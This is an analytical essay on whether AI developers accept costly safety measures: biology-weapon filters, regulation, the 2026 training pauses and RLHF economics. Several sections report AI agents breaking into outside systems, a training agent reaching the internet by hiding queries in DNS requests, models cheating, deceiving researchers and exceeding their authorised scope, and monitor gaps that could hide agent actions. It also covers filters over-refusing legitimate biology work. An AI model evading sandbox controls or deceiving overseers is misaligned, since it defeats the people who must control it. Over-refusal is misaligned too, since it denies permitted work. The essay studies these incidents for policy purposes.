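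The broad filter lowered the model's scores in independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the older model handled about 8% of Fable 5's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Customers compare models on such scores, so the filter also affected how the product looked to people with no interest in biology.

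In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Patients could then ask about lab results, and doctors got more help with clinical work. But the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

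Those customers can use other models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, compares models' responses to a question about removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An expert molecular biologist graded the answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, at 85% each. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. The older Claude Opus 5 also answered, for $2.15, and scored 75%. One question graded by one person is weak evidence of which model is best at biology, but a laboratory that meets several such refusals has an obvious reason to switch.

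The author also found the filters inconsistent. In the same week, a Claude Opus model refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Anthropic has tried to keep scientists as customers by exempting those it can vet. In 2025 it offered exemptions to organisations whose legitimacy and security it had checked. By September 2026 it was selling one model under two names. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the version for everyone and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with safeguards designed for vetted security and life science users. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users for access to advanced capabilities. In the adoption rule, vetting lowers c because it recovers some of the customers the filter affects most. It also favours large institutions over a student or a small firm that can't easily prove its credentials.

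When a developer's filter drives customers to rivals that don't have one, the developer loses revenue and the filter protects the public less. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a request that the classifier blocked in May 2026. The request was for help with a grant application to study changes that would make a virus more dangerous, and it came through an intermediary service that automatically sent whatever Claude refused to other developers' models with looser safeguards.

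### Who adopted filters, and why

OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025 with a monitor that blocked requests related to biological and chemical threats. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers aimed only at biological weapons. It added them under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it had written for itself in 2023. The policy called for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined that Opus 4 reached this threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It left them off Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time.

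OpenAI went further in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI was also acting on its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and treated the product as having "High" capability in biology, again without firm evidence that it did. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage filter in which a fast classifier detects conversations about biology and passes them to a slower, more careful model. Anthropic's later two-stage system works similarly, but its first stage looks for attempts at misuse rather than for a topic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check in the background so that customers don't have to wait for it.

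Anthropic published its method in early 2025, which may have influenced OpenAI's decisions. But OpenAI introduced its monitor in April, before Opus 4 launched, so it was not responding to that launch. The safety policies themselves spread by imitation. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that other leading companies released their own versions after Anthropic's, and that all of them were voluntary.

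Google also screens its models' traffic. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early warning for biological weapons under its Frontier Safety Framework. The same month, xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons in its documentation for Grok 4. Like OpenAI, both companies had written their own policies before they added filters, while European law was just starting to apply.

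Developers that let people download their models can filter traffic on their own servers, but they cannot make anyone else do so. Meta has offered a free classifier called Llama Guard since 2023, but whoever runs a downloaded Llama model decides whether to use it. People who run downloaded DeepSeek or Kimi models also choose whether to filter. Kimi and DeepSeek answered the question about clinical samples through a service that connects customers to many companies' models. That question was harmless, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a dangerous one.

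### What the law now requires

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described Anthropic's blocking as voluntary and wrote that there were no legal guardrails against such misuse. The second claim is too strong if it includes the duties of AI developers, although no European or Californian rule requires this particular filter.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI output, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code lists filtering requests and answers as one example of a suitable safeguard but sets no minimum detection rate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta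 refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines, up to the same maximum as for unmarked AI output.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. A company that makes a significant change to its plan must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

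Both laws came after the first filters, so neither can have forced Anthropic or OpenAI to build them, though both companies could see European rules coming. The laws matter more for keeping the filters in place. A company that switched its filter off in 2025 would have broken only its own promise, but now it would have to defend the decision to a regulator. This raises p in the adoption rule. In California, though, a company writes its own plan, so it can still choose a modest one.

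### Whether firms paid for strangers' safety

These events may show that AI companies will make sacrifices for protection that benefits only outsiders. Anthropic accepted extra computing, refusals and lost scientific work without being able to estimate the benefit. The FAA had a few fuel tank explosions to count, but Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that the risk of AI helping someone to build a biological weapon had not been established by evidence and could not be reliably quantified.

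Anthropic probably paid a noticeable computing bill for several months before it had a cheap filter. This is some evidence against the other reading, that the companies paid for filters only once the price was low and the alternative was a scandal. Cunningham and colleagues do write that the first version's costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. But Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and the version that added only 1% to computing came the following winter. If that 1% is 3.5% of what the previous generation cost, the previous generation added about 29%, close to the 23.7% published in January 2025. This is a rough inference, because the figures cover different models and the company called its overhead at launch "moderate".

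The refusal figures fit the second reading better. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had cut false alarms tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since Opus 4's launch, according to CyberScoop. From a starting rate of 0.38%, that implies about 0.08% at launch, in line with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation. Customers notice refusals but not the computing cost. Anthropic launched the filter after it had removed most of the false alarms, and then only for its most expensive model.

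The company had also limited its commitment in advance. In its safeguards report, it interprets the policy as not requiring measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Because the company itself judges which costs are disproportionate, it has not promised to accept large ones.

Anthropic's policy also gave the company a commercial reason to adopt the filter. It barred the release of a sufficiently dangerous model without strong safeguards, so Anthropic needed the filter to sell the model at all. American regulators created a similar incentive when they let twin-engine jets fly long ocean routes if their engines were reliable enough. But the FAA controlled that permission, whereas Anthropic wrote its own rule and could change it.

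Blocking nearly all biology in Fable 5 made the model much less useful to biologists and lost Anthropic some sales, but it saved many more sales by letting the company sell the model to programmers, lawyers and everyone else weeks or months earlier. This is better evidence that a company will give up a small market to open a large one than that it will pay for strangers' safety with nothing in return. Anthropic did still accept a delay for professional biologists and their public complaints, which a less careful company could have avoided by launching with a weaker filter.

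Fear of a scandal is harder to measure, but it was clearly present by 2026. An Irish Times headline quotes a warning that "one screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science. The newspaper reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind increased their work on biological safeguards after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about hacking. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its Astra model for misbehaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools, which the company says takes significant computing power. OpenAI added this monitoring after a public embarrassment, but the 2025 biology filters came before any known attack that AI had helped to cause.

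The cost of these filters may also rise again. The 2026 improvements made it cheaper to check each request, but developers have reason to block more kinds of request as models become more capable. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question that Opus 5 had answered, and its refusal message attributed the stronger safeguards to the model's greater capability. If biology becomes one of the most profitable uses of AI, a broad filter will cost far more in lost sales than in computing, and developers will have to recover most of those sales by vetting customers.

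## Pausing training and holding back releases

A filter removes a small part of what a model can do for customers, but a company that stops training a model or holds back a finished one gives up the whole product for a while. It may also leave expensive computers idle and give customers time to move to a rival. Since 2023, developers have promised to stop under certain conditions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work after their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

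### Promises to stop

The Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic added its biology filters, began in 2023 with a pledge to stop if a model reached a defined level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause the training of powerful models. The promise was easier to make because Anthropic did not yet know which model would reach that level or what stopping would cost.

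In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped the company's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on risks. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" but not hard commitments, and accepts that missing one would "reflect poorly" on it.

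Anthropic justified the change by arguing that some old requirements had distorted its safety work and that people had wrongly read the policy as irrevocable. The text had always warned that the company might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One objection is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is most expensive, which is when rivals are close behind, and the new version leaves Anthropic free to continue in that situation. A public pledge raises p in the adoption rule because a company that breaks its word loses reputation. Anthropic lowered that penalty by rewriting the pledge.

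OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure, with two levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a "High" model, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For a "Critical" model, which could open new routes, it needs safeguards while the model is still in development.

Under the April 2025 update, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which relays a report in Fortune. The earlier policy barred the release of any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI said the update focused more sharply on the most serious risks and gave its staff clearer rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing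 its safety commitments, although his complaint was about the testing of models that had received further training.

A company can reasonably argue for an exception when a rival has moved first. If someone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, another company prevents little harm by withholding its own. But this argument applies only to harm caused by users. If a company's own agents break into other people's systems, a rival's equally dangerous model does nothing to reduce the damage, and two such models can do more damage than one. The incidents of 2026 were caused by companies' own agents.

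### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic interrupted its training twice before any of these incidents became public, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, after the model began cheating and writing notes in its code to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned. In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for about a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Some rewarded cheating, and others did not work.

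OpenAI also acted early in one case. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after the model failed in ways the usual tests had not caught.

The larger pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into four other services. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents because an outside testing company had mistakenly left internet access open. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities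 and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

| When it began | Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
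| After the July disclosures | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days at most |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it had stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting that work resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued and customers could still use OpenAI's products.

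OpenAI's second reason to slow down was Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August it said Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking, which under its framework meant the model needed stronger safeguards before development could continue. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks.

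For a few days the two companies seemed to have swapped roles. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". The post of 31 August then showed that Anthropic had been pausing some of its work that month.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its new safeguards good enough for release. It warned customers that extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking. Astra went on sale in September.

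The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the person behind a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how the agent reached the internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it guessed that the question came from a public test of web research, downloaded the test's data from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. It then found that DNS, the system that converts web addresses into numerical addresses, could still reach the internet. By hiding questions in DNS requests, it got an outside chatbot to reply that the capital of France is Paris, then sent 18 more questions.

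OpenAI's monitor detected the problem after about 15 minutes, and an employee began investigating three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because it did not stop automatically and people were unsure whether to stop it. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts before pausing the activity.

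OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, although the training had already penalised what the agent did. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI counted the 11 days from the incident, so the wider pause, which it decided on later, was probably shorter.

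During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their environments. After the Hugging Face attack, it had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging in and collecting measurements. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The August repairs had missed these serious faults. OpenAI fixed them and began training its most capable models with no internet access.

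In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, the model had been expected to work much better without human help than GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The new model has the Critical rating for hacking and is the company's first public model with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

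Meta said in September that it, too, had delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns. A month earlier, the trade publication PYMNTS had contrasted Meta with OpenAI under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

### What a two-week pause costs

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. A rough estimate of the cost of idle computers is

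cost = (C / 26) × s × i

where C is the company's yearly spending on computing, s is the share that the paused work normally uses, and i is the fraction of that capacity that stands idle instead of doing something else. Dividing by 26 gives two weeks' spending.

None of the three is public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion on computing. That averages $171 billion a year over five years, but spending is rising fast, so the 2026 figure must be well below the average. The table assumes $50 billion for 2026.

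| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share used by the paused work (s) | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Fraction standing idle (i) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Cost of a two-week pause | $24 million | $96 million | $577 million |

The middle figure equals about 17 hours of OpenAI's revenue at the $50 billion a year reported for late 2026. The true figure may be nearer the low one, since the company kept running smaller experiments and presumably moved some computers to other tasks. It could be higher if researchers needed the paused models for all their other work.

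A delayed release could cost more. Suppose a new model would add $5 billion a year to sales, or $13.7 million a day. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and its successor arrived on 17 November, so the delay lasted between 17 and 47 days. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost $230 million to $640 million in sales, less what it saved by not serving those customers.

The revenue figures show no clear loss of this kind. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report of 3 December, relays that OpenAI's revenue stayed near $50 billion a year from the end of September to the end of November, almost 20% below its internal target. The Journal's sources blamed the cool reception of GPT-6.2, not the pauses. The pauses may still have had some effect, because a company that had not lost weeks of training might have released a better model. The same report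 puts OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, at nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out and in the mid-30s later. If customers switch that quickly, a developer has good reason to fear releasing a model a few weeks late.

Permanent safeguards may cost more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it covers, and Anthropic's biology filter adds about 1%. In the middle case above, the paused work uses $5 billion of computing a year. If half of that goes on running the models and the rest on updating them, monitoring costs $500 million a year, and its total cost exceeds that of the pause after ten weeks.

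In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and stayed for three months, the staff time cost about $19 million. The features that customers didn't get were probably worth more.

### Whether the companies gained by stopping

There are good reasons to think the companies gained something from these pauses, which makes the pauses weaker evidence that a developer will accept a safety fix that brings it no benefit.

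By August, OpenAI's agents had attacked a well-known company, and OpenAI was finding more incidents in its records. One agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits and regulation and made investors wary. In the adoption rule, p was unusually large.

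OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Businesses want agents that can work alone with their files and accounts, so an agent that exceeds its authority is a faulty product as well as a danger to others. It was also easier for OpenAI to wait because GPT-6 Astra had just gone on sale and was doing well. The cancellation therefore looks much like a manufacturer withdrawing a defective model before launch.

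A September commentary, *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, pointed out that neither company had paused completely and that both were still releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose training had probably ended some time before. According to the commentary, Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning was probably much more expensive than its pause in hacking tests.

The evidence of restraint is strongest where customers could not have noticed the fault. As far as the reports show, the September agent harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI could have closed the DNS gap, kept the model and resumed within days, but it gave up the model and told the public. It also slowed work on Astra before that model had done any harm, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted its measures were not simply a reaction to the attack.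 But a company in trouble would say that whether or not it was true, and after July OpenAI could expect harsh treatment if a model it already suspected caused a second break-in.

Anthropic's actions before July are better evidence because the company was not yet under that pressure. But its February rollback removed cheating that would have made the model worse at real work. One fix in April had almost no commercial benefit. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which risks the concealment METR had warned about. Customers would not notice this, and a model trained this way might even look better behaved. Anthropic fixed the problem as part of a larger overhaul that also repaired broken tasks, so it is unclear whether it would have frozen its work for a month for this reason alone. The account also comes from Anthropic, which published it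 after the incidents had given it a reason to show how careful it had been.

The 2026 pauses show that developers will stop for days or weeks to contain a scandal or repair a faulty product, but they don't show that a developer would stop for months over a danger that customers and the press couldn't see, while a rival kept going.

### Asking rivals to slow down too

Anthropic's August post separates pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the industry, which needs an agreement. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter in July calling for more coordination. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating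 the speed of progress among companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment.

An invented example shows why a company might want an agreement before it pauses training. Two firms are each considering a two-week pause, which would cost each firm $100 million in idle computers. By pausing, a firm avoids $200 million in expected penalties and lost reputation. If it pauses alone, it also loses $300 million of business to the other firm. The table gives the first firm's gain or loss.

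| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | +$100 million | −$200 million |
| Firm continues | +$300 million | $0 |

Each firm makes more money by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and gain nothing. They would both have gained $100 million by pausing together. If the expected penalties rise above $400 million, each firm does better by pausing even if the other doesn't. That fits what happened in the summer of 2026, when both companies paused without an agreement soon after their agents had caused a scandal.

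The example also shows why Anthropic asks for a mechanism that outsiders can verify. A firm that secretly continues training while its rival pauses makes $300 million, so neither can rely on a promise alone. Verification is difficult, however. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Checking whether a company has stopped a training run may be easier than checking its software, since large runs need a lot of computing power, but an evaluator would still need access to the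 company's records.

The word "lawful" in Anthropic's request matters because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government can avoid this problem by imposing the same duty on everyone. OpenAI took that route in August, when it asked California to amend its law on frontier developers. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the changes would require companies to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI already does this, so the amendment would cost it little and would make its competitors bear a similar expense. The request serves OpenAI's interests, but the monitoring would also protect the public.

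Unlike monitoring, a general slowdown would also suit the leading companies, because it could preserve their lead over smaller rivals. Meta has less reason to want one. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the Muse delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. If Meta stayed out of an agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI would still face a rival that had not slowed down.

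## What fast adoption of paying fixes can show about the others

OpenAI and Anthropic were under heavy pressure when they paused parts of their work in 2026, so the pauses don't settle whether developers will accept a safety fix that earns them nothing. Some researchers see a more hopeful sign in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the leading developers adopted without any law requiring it. Its success is reasonable evidence that many future safety fixes will also improve the product, as RLHF did, but very weak evidence that developers will adopt fixes that don't.

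### The hopeful argument

RLHF began as safety work and spread because it was useful. AE Studio does alignment research and wants governments to fund more of it. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that the leading developers use RLHF because competition requires it, whatever they think about safety, and compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed the plane's light, agile design as naive, but it outperformed heavier fighters, and air forces around the world bought it without sharing its designers' theories.

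Developers don't need good intentions to adopt a safety fix that improves their product. If a method made advanced AI safe and also so much more capable that no competitor could do without it, careless developers would adopt it as quickly as careful ones, with no law or agreement. But a busy developer has no reason to bother with a fix that neither costs nor earns anything.

Commercial demand for safe behaviour may also grow as AI systems do more. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it, but a company that gives an agent access to its files and accounts bears the consequences of what the agent does. If a hypothetical agent takes 50 steps to finish a job and has a 1% chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, it finishes without doing anything unauthorised 60% of the time. Better training that cuts the chance to 0.1% would raise that to 95%. Many businesses would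 pay for that improvement, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not stay within its authority.

Fixes that cost something today may become cheap. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, a companion to AE Studio's essay, points out that solar power fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Anthropic's filter against biological weapons also became cheaper, though it cost much less to begin with. AI may speed up such work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents acted as alignment researchers. The agents' methods for reducing deception in a model raised its safety scores while preserving its abilities. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the results depend on how well its tests capture deception.

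AE Studio lists ten recent research papers in which a method often described as a safety measure also improved performance. In one, a small model trained to correct a larger model's answers made those answers more helpful, harmless and honest. In another, a model that looks up documents made up less information after training on feedback about factual accuracy. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made the same general claim in 2022, after finding that RLHF improved their large models on most standard tests.

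### Disputes over the negative tax

Critics of this argument accept that safety and usefulness often improve together, but they disagree about what to call the tax and how to measure it. One objection is that a method can improve a product overall even though its safety part has a downside. For example, an agent can do its job better by predicting whether each action will work before taking it. Also predicting whether the action will hurt someone takes slightly longer.

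Defenders reply that some methods, such as RLHF, by their nature make a model both more useful and better behaved, because a raw language model is neither. That is true of teaching a model to follow instructions, but developers can still do this without teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, as OpenAI did when it let InstructGPT comply with harmful instructions.

A developer can also profit from its alignment work while a safe system remains more expensive to build than a dangerous one. Suppose that $2 billion of alignment work improves a developer's current models enough to earn it $3 billion, so the work pays for itself. If a far more powerful system would cost $50 billion to build without regard for safety and $70 billion to build safely, a rival that ignores safety would still spend $20 billion less. The developer might also have earned $5 billion by spending the same $2 billion on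 making its models faster, in which case choosing alignment work cost it $2 billion in profit.

Some critics argue that RLHF has made the overall problem worse. They say it made AI more profitable, which attracted more investment, and trained models to avoid bad behaviour that people can recognise, which may hide the rest. The same method can train a model to catch spam or to write spam that people believe, and writing it is probably easier. This argument shows that a method's popularity is a poor measure of how much risk it removes. It doesn't prove that the world would be safer without RLHF, since developers might have found another way to make models useful, and trained models do refuse some dangerous requests.

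Some types of research are also likely to be more profitable than others. Customers clearly want models that follow instructions. Research on how a model computes its answers, or on whether it might hide its intentions during testing, may matter more for severe risks, but a company looking for sales would usually do better to spend that money on a cheaper or more capable model.

### A Bayesian estimate of developers' motives

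Knowing that a developer adopted RLHF barely helps to tell whether it is careful or careless. A careful developer would have adopted RLHF to make its models safer and more useful, but a careless one would have adopted it anyway because users preferred the result.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much it helps. Let H1 be the hypothesis that developers adopt any effective fix they can afford, and H2 that they adopt only what pays. The rule is

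odds of H1 after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if H1 is true / chance if H2 is true)

In the table, H1 and H2 start out equally likely. All the chances are invented to show how the rule works, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Chance if H1 is true | Chance if H2 is true | Ratio | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
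| Developers quickly adopt a fix that pays | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A developer withholds a cheap fix that doesn't pay | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 28% |
| Developers accept a costly pause | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 44% |

The quick adoption of RLHF raises the probability of H1 by about one percentage point. OpenAI's decision to withhold its text watermark lowers it by much more, because a developer that adopted every affordable fix would probably have released the watermark. On these figures, it would take about 18 separate cases like RLHF to cancel out one like the watermark. The pauses of 2026 support H1 because a developer that cared only about profit would have been less likely to pause.

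The final figure depends heavily on how one reads the watermark and the pauses.

| Change to the example | Final probability of H1 |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Leave out RLHF altogether | 43% |
| Technical doubts gave even a careful developer good reason to withhold the watermark (0.5 instead of 0.3 under H1) | 57% |
| After the scandals, even a developer that cared only about profit would probably have paused (0.5 instead of 0.3 under H2) | 32% |
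| Both of those changes | 44% |
| Add the biology filters (0.8 under H1, 0.6 under H2) | 51% |
| Begin at 80% instead of 50% | 76% |
| Begin at 20% instead of 50% | 17% |

Someone who believes OpenAI's technical reasons for holding back its watermark will be more hopeful about the adoption of safety fixes that don't improve the product than someone who thinks the company was protecting its sales. The adoption of RLHF barely changes either person's estimate. Anthropic's adoption of biology filters changes it only moderately, because the company's own policy gave it a commercial reason to adopt them.

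Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. For example, if H2 is true, learning that OpenAI withheld a watermark should not change the chance that it later paused its training. That is doubtful, because the same managers made both decisions, and a company criticized for one might act differently in the other. The assumption matters most for paying fixes. Ten independent cases like RLHF would raise the probability of H1 from 50% to 63%. But if developers adopted RLHF and nine variations on it for the same reason, that customers liked the result, the ten cases count as one and the probability stays near 51%.

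Nothing can disprove H1 if any refusal can count as a fix the developer couldn't afford, or H2 if any sacrifice can count as an investment in reputation. As with the adoption rule, the costs and gains have to be estimated independently. The two hypotheses also don't cover every possibility. A developer may make small sacrifices but not large ones, and its attitude may change when it goes public or falls behind a rival.

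### Fixes that nobody proposes

Known safety fixes are not a fair sample of possible ones. Researchers want their methods to be used, so they have less reason to work on one that would make the product worse. If they do publish such a method and no company adopts it, people soon forget it.

Suppose there are 100 possible safety fixes, of which 20 would improve the product and 80 would only add cost. Researchers develop 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80. Companies adopt 14 of the developed fixes that improve the product and four of those that only add cost. Of the 18 fixes in use, 78% improve the product, although only 20% of the possible fixes would. The numbers are invented, but a similar gap will appear whenever both researchers and companies prefer fixes that improve the product.

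AE Studio chose its ten papers to show that safety can be a competitive advantage, so the papers can't show how often it is. The main results of four of them are better scores in mathematics, common sense or planning. A model that reasons more accurately may be safer in some uses, but a company would want those improvements even if it didn't care about safety. Another paper is about limiting the loss of a model's abilities during RLHF, so it is evidence that RLHF has a positive tax, though researchers can reduce it.

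Selection in which cases become public can also make developers look worse than they are. Journalists reported on OpenAI's watermark because insiders told them about an argument over it, whereas a company that quietly makes a small sacrifice for safety gives them little to report. In April 2026, Anthropic repaired training runs that were rewarding or penalising its model's written reasoning, but the public learned of it only in August. Developers may make other sacrifices that outsiders never hear about, though they have an interest in publicising the ones that make them look good.

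### Whom the fix protects

Buyers are more willing to pay for their own safety than for a stranger's. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, gives an example from the economist Hal Varian. Someone might well spend $20 on antivirus software to stop a virus from destroying their hard disk. But around 2000 a typical virus used the infected computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft, and the owner had much less reason to pay to prevent that.

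A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, and it still took laws to get most people to wear one. Buyers have less reason to want AI fixes that protect only outsiders. Users benefit when a model follows their instructions, but text watermarks benefit readers and teachers, and filters against biological weapons benefit the general public.

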